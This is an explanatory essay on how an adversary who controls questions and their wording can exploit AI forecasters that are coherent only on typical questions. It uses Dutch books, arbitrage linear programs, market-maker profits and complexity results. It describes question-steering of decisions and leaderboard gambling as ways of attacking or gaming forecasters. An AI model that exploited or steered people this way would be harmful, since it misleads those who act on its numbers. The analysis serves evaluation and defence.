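# Exploiting AI forecasters whose probabilities are consistent only on typical questions

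## Calibration, coherence and who chooses the questions

An AI forecaster is a system that answers a question about an uncertain event with a probability. Most current ones consist of one or more language models and a program that searches for recent news, passes the articles and the question to the models, and extracts a percentage from the end of the reply. A typical question, from a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in spring 2026, was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15.

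A forecaster can do well on individual questions like that and still give inconsistent answers, such as a 50% chance that a candidate wins and a 70% chance that somebody else does. How much this matters depends heavily on who picks the questions.

### Scoring one answer at a time

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

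Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which it gives probability p, a share p happens: rain on seven of every ten days with a 70% forecast. This can be surprisingly undemanding. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, one per cardinal, about who will become pope. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed one gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. That forecaster is badly calibrated, since one in five of the 10% events happened, and is obviously the one to listen to. (The Brier score does get this right, at roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099.)

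Calibration and coherence scores depend on both the forecaster and the question distribution, meaning the population from which the test questions come. The same forecaster can get a different score when the questions come from a different population.

### How accurate the best systems are

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The main comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets and public data series. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top one, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. An earlier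 update, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had reported a Brier score of 0.102 for the best model, which was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters' score.

The institute concedes a weakness in the comparison, which rests on a statistical extrapolation because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from the commercial forecasting firm Good Judgment, emphasizes this weakness. Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that is far from statistically significant and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

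A forecaster that matches strong humans may still not beat a market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than that price, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests.

### From the benchmark to the world

*Pitfalls* gives four reasons to doubt that a benchmark score carries over to real forecasting, one of which is that the model may be copying human forecasts. Many benchmark questions come from sites where people have already been betting for months or years, so a model that has read the site, or can search it, may just repeat the crowd's forecast. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model that forecast and measuring how much the model can improve on it.

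Another reason is that a forecaster can do well by gambling. In September 2024, for example, nearly all of a long list of questions about American politics in 2025 would have depended on who won the presidential election. An honest forecaster works out each answer under both results and averages them. A forecaster that treats one result as certain has a roughly even chance of scoring very well or very badly, and if enough systems enter, one that gambled and got lucky will tend to top the leaderboard. The proposed remedy is to test over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event determines the ranking.

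Question sets also favor some topics over others. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulate, 3,353 concern security and defense, and 3,220 of those come from a few templates applied to a single database of armed conflict. Polymarket leans toward cryptocurrency prices and sports, while Manifold includes personal questions, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym.

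The last problem is that the forecaster with the better score can be the easier one to exploit. Suppose 50 questions are coin tosses and 50 are about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.125. Another forecaster gives every rare event a 5% chance but lowers its coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, so it scores about 0.10 overall. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, but anyone who knows about the rare events would much rather bet against it.

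Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that any of these problems has inflated a published result. They claim that it could have happened, possibly without anyone intending it, and that this makes the results hard to trust. That seems fair. But all four problems arise even when nobody is trying to exploit the forecaster. Someone who picks questions in order to exploit it is no longer drawing from the benchmark's question distribution, so the score doesn't measure how well the forecaster does on those questions.

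### Coherence and the Dutch book

Stated probabilities are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes fits all of them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the example of a model that gives 0.5 to Trump being elected president and 0.7 to someone other than Trump being elected. No distribution fits both numbers, because exactly one of the two events must happen and the numbers add up to 1.2. A consistency check tests one relation that coherence requires, here that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1.

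The mismatch lets a bettor make a guaranteed profit if the forecaster will trade at its own probabilities. Each probability is then the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The bettor sells the forecaster the Trump ticket for $0.50 and the other ticket for $0.70, collecting $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor hands back $1 and keeps $0.20 whoever wins. (If the prices had summed to less than $1, the bettor would have bought both tickets.) A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at the forecaster's own prices, that lose the forecaster money in every outcome. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book is possible exactly when the prices are incoherent.

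*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures this with the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. The Trump pair involves two $1 tickets, so its arbitrage profit is 0.10. The measure is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, and it can be computed before the election.

A coherent forecaster can still be a bad one. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A bettor couldn't make a Dutch book against this forecaster, but could expect to profit just by betting that stocks won't rise by exactly that amount.

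### A thousand pairs

Suppose a benchmark asks about an event but never about its negation. The forecaster's Brier score would be the same whether it would have given the negation 0.3 or 0.9, so the score doesn't measure whether the two probabilities are consistent.

Calibration has the same gap. A forecaster that answers 0.6 to every question is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where 60% of the questions resolve "yes". It would also answer 0.6 to every negation, so its probabilities for each question and its negation sum to 1.2, which exposes it to a Dutch book. If the negations are added to the benchmark, the forecaster is no longer calibrated, because only half of the combined questions resolve "yes". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the general point that calibration depends on the evaluation distribution, and that plainly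 incoherent estimators can pass a calibration test.

Some benchmarks do include linked questions. In the original design of *ForecastBench* (2024), 500 of the 1,000 questions for language models combined two events and required a probability for each joint outcome. The 200 questions for humans included no such combinations.

Asking a forecaster about both an event and its negation helps less if the inconsistencies are then averaged, because the average can hide a few large ones. Suppose the forecaster answers 1,000 such pairs, and its two probabilities sum to exactly 1 on 990 of them and to 1.2 on the other 10. The average gap from 1 is 10 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 0.002, which looks like rounding error. A bettor who picks pairs at random and sells the forecaster a $1 ticket on each side, priced at its stated probabilities, makes an average of $0.002 per pair. A bettor who picks only the 10 inconsistent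 pairs makes $0.20 on each, a hundred times as much, with no risk.

The problem barely affects the Brier score either. Lowering both answers in a bad pair by 0.1 makes the pair coherent and improves its average score by 0.01, whichever way the event turns out. Averaged over all 1,000 pairs, the improvement is 0.0001. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a gap between the best model and superforecasters that was 170 times larger.

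An auditor who checks 50 of the 1,000 pairs at random will miss all 10 bad ones about 60% of the time. The bettor can keep looking, and can recognize a bad pair by adding two numbers, without any knowledge of politics or economics.

### Three things an adversary may want

A Dutch book guarantees the bettor a profit. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes the standard setup, in which a "cunning bettor" knows the forecaster's announced odds and has no information about the world that the forecaster lacks. The bettor relies only on those odds, so a forecaster that is coherent across all the questions on which it takes bets is safe from this particular attack.

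A calibrated and coherent forecaster can still lose money on average to a bettor who knows more. Say a forecaster gives 0.30 to 200 events. Half are of a kind that happens 50% of the time, and half are of a kind that happens 10% of the time. Overall 60 of the 200 happen, so the forecaster is calibrated, and if it gives every negation 0.70, each pair is coherent too. But a bettor who can tell the two kinds apart can buy tickets on the first kind and sell tickets on the second, all at $0.30, and make an average of $0.20 per ticket. Some of those tickets will lose, and the bettor has to know something about the world or about where this forecaster tends to go wrong. The gambler in the election example above is an extreme case. Its probabilities about 2025 can be entirely coherent, yet anyone who thinks the race is close would still expect to profit by betting against it.

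The last aim involves no bet. Suppose a donor supports only candidates with at least a 40% chance of winning, and consults the forecaster that gave 0.5 and 0.7. If the question is whether the candidate will win, the forecaster answers 50% and the donor gives. If the question is whether someone else will win, it answers 70%, so the donor infers a 30% chance for the candidate and doesn't give. Whoever words the question therefore determines whether the candidate gets the money. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had this problem in mind in 1926 when he wrote that the choice of someone with such beliefs "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Armendt takes the Dutch book to be a dramatic illustration of this flaw, which would be a flaw even if no one ever bet against the forecaster.

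Honest users face a version of the same problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) consider forecasts that a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and by at least 5%. They note that if the second probability is higher than the first, it is unclear how to reconcile the two.

### When a probability is a price

We assume an adversary who controls the questions, their wording, their order and the number of separate sessions, but not what happens in the world or how the developers trained the forecaster.

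Asking each question in a fresh session helps the adversary, because the forecaster has no record of earlier answers to stay consistent with. Questions normally reach a deployed model this way, from different users with no shared context, which is why Andrews and Sarkar put each question in its own session. Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. Paleka and colleagues mention an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one random seed and 50% on another, and reasonably decline to call it broken. But a bettor who can ask twice and trade on both answers would buy at 48 cents and sell at 50.

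No one can trade against the forecaster, though, unless it (or whoever runs it) accepts bets at the probabilities it gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the sure loss follows only if the parties actually place and settle the bets, and that an agent with incoherent beliefs can always refuse. The agent is fully exposed only in what the entry calls forced betting, where it must post odds and the opponent then picks the size and direction of each bet.

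Hardly any language model is in that position when it answers a question. Andrews and Sarkar study forecasts that are not tradable, and they describe their "profits" as a measure of incoherence rather than a financial return. A bettor also gains less when the terms of trade are less generous. A forecaster that bought tickets only at 10 cents below its stated probability, and sold only at 10 cents above, would lose nothing on a pair that sums to 1.2. Paleka and colleagues compute their profits against a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that adjusts its price after each trade by a logarithmic rule, which limits its possible loss on any one market. The market maker's subsidy determines that limit, and with the $1 subsidy they use, the Trump pair guarantees a bettor about 4 cents.

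Steering a decision requires no such commitment from the forecaster. It requires only someone who reads the number and acts on it.

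## What the betting theorems prove

A forecaster that does trade at its own probabilities is in the position of a bookmaker. In 1931, the Italian mathematician de Finetti proved that customers can make a Dutch book against a bookmaker exactly when the bookmaker's prices are incoherent. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) treats this as an early theorem about arbitrage.

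### De Finetti's theorem

If some probability distribution fits the prices, no combination of bets can make money in every outcome. This half of the result is known as the converse Dutch book theorem, and its proof is short. Under that distribution, every ticket is worth its price on average, so every combination of bets has an average profit of zero. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive average. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the theorem to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955. The philosopher Alan Hájek complains in his survey *Dutch Book Arguments* that people often neglect it. Without it, coherent forecasters might be just as exploitable as incoherent ones.

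Geometry shows why incoherent prices always allow a Dutch book. The answers for an event and its negation can be plotted as a point in a square. The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent answers are the points on the straight line between them. The answers 0.5 for Trump and 0.7 for not-Trump give a point above that line, so a second line can separate this point from every coherent answer. The direction perpendicular to the second line gives the bets, which in this case are equal sales of both tickets. With more events, the square becomes a higher-dimensional cube and the separating line becomes a hyperplane, as in *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018), but the idea is the same.

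Economists know another form of the result, the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which says that a market offers no riskless profit exactly when some set of probabilities makes every price fair. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats the two theorems as one statement and includes an algorithm that finds the winning bets whenever the prices are incoherent.

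Adding negations to a calibration test doesn't always expose incoherent answers. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) describes a forecaster that gives an event a probability of 1 when it will happen and 0 when it won't, but always gives its negation 0.5. If the event happens half the time, all of these answers are perfectly calibrated. Yet each pair sums to 0.5 or 1.5, so a bettor who sees the answers first can make $0.50 on every pair of tickets by buying both when the sum is 0.5 and selling both when it is 1.5. A bettor who always sold both would only break even, because the answers sum to 1 on average. Kato proves that calibrated answers are always coherent on average.

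### Computing the best bets

De Finetti's theorem proves that a Dutch book exists but doesn't give the size of its profit. Andrews and Sarkar compute that amount with a linear program, an optimization problem whose goal and constraints are linear.

The program needs a list of the possible outcomes, in just enough detail to settle every question. Write pᵢ for the forecaster's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor picks a stake bᵢ for each event, positive to buy and negative to sell. That stake costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens. The program is then:

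maximize t

subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here t is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and its largest possible value is the arbitrage profit. The total stake is capped because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

In one especially incoherent case, a model had to forecast the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the model gave the wide range. The best portfolio buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps a third of 0.0334,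 or about 0.0111.

The smallest changes that would make these three answers coherent are to raise the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lower that of the wide range by 0.0111, the same number as the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit always equals the smallest d for which the whole set of answers can be made coherent by changing each one by at most d.

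The bettor can't guarantee a profit of more than d on a total stake of 1. At the repaired prices, every portfolio has an average profit of zero under the distribution that fits those prices. The actual prices differ from the repaired ones by at most d per ticket, so the average profit at the actual prices is at most d, and the profit in the worst outcome can't be higher than the average.

The minimax theorem from game theory shows that the bettor can always get d. Suppose an opponent picks a probability distribution over the outcomes to keep the bettor's average profit low. If the opponent goes first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from the opponent's probability, and earns that gap on average. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and that smallest value is d. Because the payoff is linear in each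 player's choice, the theorem implies that the bettor can also secure d by going first, committing to a portfolio before learning anything about the outcome.

This gives the arbitrage profit a second use, as the margin that a forecaster needs in order to be safe. If it buys at d below its stated probability and sells at d above, a total stake of 1 costs the bettor an extra d, which wipes out the profit exactly. A narrower margin leaves the bettor something. And the margin that was wide enough for ten questions may be too narrow for eleven, because the arbitrage profit can rise when the bettor adds a question and can never fall. (The bettor is free to ignore the new ticket.)

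A profit is guaranteed only if the list of possible outcomes is complete. If a bettor buys tickets on an event and its supposed negation for $0.90 together, but the rules let both questions resolve "no", the bettor can lose the $0.90. Kato similarly warns that auditors will draw the wrong conclusion if they enter a logical relation wrongly. The list can also get very long, since n unrelated events have 2ⁿ possible outcomes.

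### A conjunction and a conditional

Say the forecaster gives 0.7 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.2 to both happening. No distribution fits these, because if A happens 70% of the time and B 60%, they must overlap at least 30% of the time. The conjunction is too cheap, so the bettor buys it and sells the forecaster a ticket on each part. With $1 tickets, the bettor's profit is:

| Outcome | Buy "A and B" at $0.20 | Sell A at $0.70 | Sell B at $0.60 | Total |
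|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.80 | −0.30 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| A only | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| B only | −0.20 | +0.70 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Neither | −0.20 | +0.70 | +0.60 | +1.10 |

The bettor makes at least $0.10, and $1.10 if neither event happens. Guaranteeing the $0.10 takes three tickets, so the arbitrage profit is a third of that, about 0.033. Moving each answer by 0.033 makes them coherent, at 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233.

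The ticket for a conditional question is a called-off bet. For B given A, it pays $1 if both happen and nothing if A happens without B. If A doesn't happen, the seller refunds the price. De Finetti took the fair price of this bet to be the conditional probability of B given A.

Now suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to A, 0.6 to B given A, and 0.2 to A and B together. The conjunction should have probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a bet on it is again too cheap. The bettor buys that bet, sells the bet on B that is called off if A is false, and sells 0.6 units of the bet on A for $0.30.

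| Outcome | Buy "A and B" at $0.20 | Sell "B given A" at $0.60 | Sell 0.6 units of A for $0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.80 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| A, not B | −0.20 | +0.60 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Not A | −0.20 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.10 |

The profit is exactly $0.10 in every case. The bettor sells 0.6 units of A because that sale, combined with buying the conjunction, has the same effect as buying the called-off bet. The bettor pays $0.60 if A happens and receives $1 if B happens too. The forecaster in effect pays the bettor 10 cents to take this bet, then takes it back for free.

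A bettor earns much less from mistakes in prices conditional on unlikely events. If A had a 1% chance, a conditional price 70 cents too high would earn the bettor only 0.7 cents per ticket on average, because the bet would nearly always be called off.

The price you would put on a called-off bet can differ from your conditional probability. Hájek adapts an example in which you think it unlikely that you would ever know the CIA was spying on you, given that it was. A bet on your knowing, called off if there is no spying, would still be valuable to you, because by the time you found out that the bet was on, you would know. A forecaster could reasonably give different numbers for the probability and the price, so a conditional question is safe to use in a book of bets only if people can find out whether the condition holds.

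### A book over time

The books so far use prices from a single moment. A forecaster who is coherent both today and next month can still lose to someone who trades on both dates. The philosopher David Lewis devised the standard book of this kind, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that regulators approve a merger in March, and an 80% chance that the merger closes if they do. It can't close without approval, so the forecaster gives a 40% chance that it closes. These answers are coherent. But once regulators approve the merger, the forecaster will put the chance of closing at 60% instead of 80%.

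The bettor first sells the forecaster a called-off bet on the merger's closing given approval, for $0.80. The bettor also sells it a ticket that pays $0.20 if the regulators approve, at the fair price of $0.10. If the regulators refuse, the bettor refunds the $0.80 and keeps the $0.10. If they approve, the bettor pays the forecaster $0.60 for a ticket on closing, which covers anything the bettor might owe on the called-off bet. The remaining $0.20 of the $0.80 covers the payout on the approval ticket, so the bettor again keeps the $0.10.

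Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, set out a version that needs no conditional prices. They compare the forecaster's current probability with the average of the probabilities it will give after the news, weighted by the probability it now assigns to each piece of news. For the merger, that average is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.30, against a current probability of 0.40. The bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on closing for $0.40 and buys from it, for $0.30, a contract that will pay whatever the forecaster's price for that ticket is after the regulators decide. The payment, $0.60 or nothing, is exactly enough to buy the ticket back, so the bettor makes $0.10 either way.

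They also calculate how much of the forecaster's wealth a book like this can take. A solvency rule limits the bets by requiring the forecaster to always hold enough money to cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold. Let *D* be the total variation distance between the current forecast and the averaged future one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. On a yes-or-no question, *D* is the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.10. If the forecaster starts with $1 and the bettor trades *a* tickets, the forecaster has 1 − *aD* left and may have to pay out *a*. It can therefore cover at most *a* = 1/(1 + *D*) tickets, for a sure loss of *D*/(1 + *D*), or about 9% of its wealth in the merger case.

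No other book around the same update can guarantee a larger loss. Every trade is fair under the forecaster's probabilities at the time, so only the mismatch between the two forecasts can produce a loss. The sure loss L is therefore at most D times the spread between the best and worst payoffs on the merger contracts that the two sides traded at the start. The solvency rule limits that spread to 1 − L, so L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D). Since D can't exceed 1, the forecaster can't lose more than half of what it has to one such book.

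To make this book, unlike the others, the bettor must know in advance how the forecaster will react to the news. Vineberg reports an objection from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that the bettor has no guaranteed strategy against someone who hasn't committed to a rule for changing their mind, such as a person who will just see how things look in March. The objection seems weaker for a computer program, because anyone with access to the same fixed model can show it a mock report of the approval and read off the new probability. Reason and colleagues measure incoherence in much this way, by updating a model on data drawn from its own predictions. The bettor loses the guarantee if the developer replaces the model before March.

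Being exploitable over time isn't always a mistake. William Talbott's example is a woman who had spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and she expects that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and will put the probability at 10%. She is right not to match her current probability to the one she expects to have. A forecaster that is about to lose access to a news archive is in the same position.

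### Fixed prices and moving prices

At fixed prices, a bettor can make unlimited money from one inconsistency. If the forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, a bettor who sells it a $1 ticket on each makes $0.10, and selling it a million of each makes $100,000. Paleka and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and useless as a measure, since any inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount, so they use a logarithmic market maker.

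For each dollar of subsidy, a bettor who moves an event's price from p to p′ makes log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. If the event starts at 0.5 and its negation at 0.6, the bettor does best by lowering the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the bettor loses 10.65 cents on the first market and gains 11.66 cents on the second. If it doesn't happen, the bettor gains on the first and loses on the second, and the profit is still about 1 cent. The prices now sum to 1, so no guaranteed profit remains. The bettor's total profit is about 1 cent per dollar of subsidy, whereas fixed prices offered 10 cents per pair of bets, repeatedly.

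For answers a and b to an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit per dollar of subsidy is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The bettor's profit shrinks much faster than the inconsistency does. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1, while answers of 0.5 and 0.51 sum to 1.01. The second pair is off by a tenth as much, but the bettor earns only a hundredth as much from it, about 0.0001. With a smaller gap, the bettor makes less on each ticket and trades fewer tickets before the prices meet.

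The formula also gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.10 less than 1, so at fixed prices a bettor earns $0.10 per pair from them, the same as from 0.5 and 0.6. Against the market maker, the bettor earns 0.057 from them, nearly six times as much as from 0.5 and 0.6, because profit under the logarithmic rule depends on proportional changes in price, and the bettor can more than triple a price of 0.01.

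A bettor can do something similar with a single event by asking about it in two ways. If the forecaster answers 0.7 to one wording and 0.4 to the other, the bettor can buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.7. This pair of trades is a cross-wording book, and it makes $0.30 per pair at fixed prices. Against the market maker, the bettor moves both prices to 0.555 and makes 0.095. A bettor who traded in the same way on the election model's answers of 48% and 50% on different random seeds would make only 0.0004.

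Paleka and colleagues count a consistency check as failed when this profit reaches 0.01, roughly the profit from the 0.5 and 0.6 pair. Their formula gives 0.013 for the conditional book above, which would therefore narrowly fail. These limits apply to each set of markets separately, so a bettor who finds many inconsistent sets can profit from each.

### Objections

Philosophers mostly use these theorems to argue that incoherent beliefs are irrational. The objections are mostly to that argument, not to the mathematics, but a forecaster could use a few of them to avoid losing money.

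An agent can refuse to bet, and Vineberg notes that incoherence can even be profitable. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book produces what Hájek has called a Czech book, which gives the incoherent party a sure gain. Hájek's answer is to assume that agents take favorable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent would then accept the sure gain too, so incoherence has no special advantage. These points don't much help a forecaster that must bet against an adversary.

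A forecaster could also quote separate prices for buying and selling. Hájek cites a 1961 result by the statistician C. A. B. Smith that such a forecaster can violate the laws of probability and still avoid every sure loss. With separate prices, coherence is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, a forecaster that never pays more than $0 for a $1 ticket and never sells one for less than $1 can't lose money, but its prices are useless as forecasts.

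Another difficulty, the package problem, is that someone who would accept each bet in a Dutch book alone needn't accept them all together. In Vineberg's example, a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets, but he won't take both, because he could lose his fare. De Finetti's reply was to keep the stakes small, though Ramsey had already noted that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Others measure the stakes in utility, meaning how much the agent values each result, so that needs like the bus fare no longer distort the betting prices. Hájek makes the good objection that utility is usually defined through a theorem, also due to Ramsey, that already derives probabilities from consistent preferences, so anyone who has that theorem hardly needs the Dutch book.

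An AI forecaster can't easily defend itself by refusing packages of bets. If it answers each question in a fresh session, it sees only one bet. Whoever runs it would have to track all the open bets and work out their combined payoff.

Armendt gives the most popular response to these problems, which is that the real fault is valuing the same thing in two ways, whether or not anyone bets. The philosopher Brian Skyrms also defends this view. The philosopher David Christensen objects that somebody who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" has made a mistake about the world, and that it would be odd to call this a defect in their preferences. Vineberg thinks the argument does show a defect in how the agent evaluates options, but only on the assumption that the agent uses its probabilities to value bets in the standard way. That assumption is reasonable for the donor who gives only to candidates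 with a 40% chance, since the donor acts on the number directly.

But not every incoherent forecaster assigns two values to the same thing. Vineberg considers a person who is less than fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they haven't heard about the proof. A bettor who knows of the proof can buy tickets on the theorem from them for less than the tickets will pay out, and is certain to profit. Yet the person has given only one answer to the question, and may have weighed the available evidence well. Vineberg doubts that rationality requires anyone to eliminate every such inconsistency, an effort that for most people would be "both hopeless and counterproductive".

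## Whether any forecaster can be coherent on every question

A person who doubts Fermat's Last Theorem is incoherent only because they don't know a proof. A forecaster can be incoherent on ordinary questions for the same reason. An adversary can combine any number of events with "and", "or" and "not", and the logical relations among the resulting questions can be as hard to work out as a proof.

### Why checking coherence is hard

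*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives a small example. A doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, while surveys find each gene in 60% of patients. Together these give six answers: 0.6 for each gene, and 1 for each of the three statements that a patient has at least one gene from a given pair. No answer looks wrong alone, but the first three imply that patients have 1.8 of the genes on average, and the doctor's hypothesis requires at least 2. At these probabilities, a bettor can buy a ticket on each gene that pays $1 if the next patient has it, for $1.80 in total, and sell a ticket on each pair that pays $1 if the patient has either gene, for $3 in total. The bettor then makes at least $0.20 whatever genes the patient has.

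Three genes allow only eight possible outcomes, but 40 events allow about a trillion. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a solution can be checked quickly, in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. Such a method for one would solve them all.

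Deciding whether a set of answers is coherent is in NP because coherent answers always have a short proof. If m answers fit some probability distribution, they also fit one that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 outcomes. For 40 answers, a forecaster could list at most 41 outcomes with their probabilities, and anyone could add these up to check that they match every answer.

Testing coherence is also as hard as any problem in NP. If a forecaster gives probability 1 to every condition on a list, its answers are coherent exactly when some outcome meets all the conditions. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast test of coherence would solve it quickly too.

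Checking whether forecasts are coherent stays hard even if each question involves at most two events. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove this using a graph-coloring problem, which can be restated as forecasts about a timetable. Suppose a forecaster gives every committee in a parliament a one-third chance of meeting on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. It gives no chance to a committee meeting on two of these days, or to two committees with a common member meeting on the same day. If a timetable without clashes exists, the forecasts are coherent, because rotating the days produces three such timetables and the forecaster can give each a probability of one third. If none exists, the forecasts are incoherent. Checking the forecasts therefore determines whether such a timetable is possible. The same proof covers conditional probabilities, so asking for them doesn't make the check any easier.

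These results are about the worst case, and many sets of questions are easy. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast algorithm for questions about at most two events each, if the links between events form a tree, with no loops.

### A bettor has the same difficulty

When a forecaster's answers are coherent, there is always a short proof that they are, but there may be no short proof that incoherent answers are incoherent. To be certain that a set of bets is a Dutch book, the bettor must know its payoff in the worst outcome, and finding that outcome among a trillion can be NP-hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related point by Kennedy and Chihara, that an incoherent agent who is forced to bet may still escape a Dutch book if making one would require knowing a very complicated logical truth.

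This is weak protection against a bettor who writes the questions. The bettor can multiply two 400-digit primes, publish only the product, and ask whether the smaller prime ends in 7. A forecaster that can't factor the number might reasonably answer 25%. The bettor knows the answer and buys or sells accordingly.

### Two extreme forecasters

Checking somebody else's answers is hard, but a forecaster can make its own answers coherent with very little work. It picks one possible outcome, then answers 1 to every question that is true in that outcome and 0 to the rest. Working out whether a long logical combination is true in one known outcome is quick. No Dutch book is possible, because the answers fit a distribution that puts all its probability on that outcome. But this forecaster would be certain about every coin toss and wrong about half of them. (It also needs a possible outcome to start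 from. If the events obey complicated rules, as the committees do, even finding one may be hard.)

The opposite extreme is a forecaster that gives every possible outcome a probability above 0. If this forecaster is coherent on all logical combinations, it can solve the satisfiability problem, because its probability that every condition on a list holds is above 0 if some outcome meets them all, and exactly 0 otherwise. It therefore can't always answer quickly unless a fast method exists for every problem in NP.

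The difficulty arises even when the forecaster's view of the world is simple. Forty independent fair coin tosses have a very simple distribution, but to find the exact probability that they meet a complicated condition, the forecaster has to count the outcomes that satisfy it.

Approximate answers are much easier to get, and they limit how much a bettor can gain. Andrews and Sarkar's result implies that if every answer is within 0.01 of a coherent set, the arbitrage profit is at most 0.01. A forecaster could estimate each answer by drawing 1,000 random outcomes and counting how often the event occurs. For an event with a 30% chance, this estimate is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. But if the forecaster draws a new sample for each question, it might give an event 0.31 and its negation 0.71, and a bettor can profit because these sum to more than 1.

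### Answering from a fixed sample

The forecaster can remove even that profit by using the same sample for every question. It could simulate an election 1,000 times, store the results, and answer each question with the share of stored results in which the answer is yes. These answers are no less accurate than before, and they are exactly coherent because they all come from one distribution that gives each stored result a probability of 1/1,000. Answering each question takes 1,000 quick evaluations.

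The forecaster can be exploited on any event that happens in none of its stored results. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, in which case the forecaster will give away a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The bettor can't lose money, but this isn't a Dutch book, because the bettor usually just breaks even.

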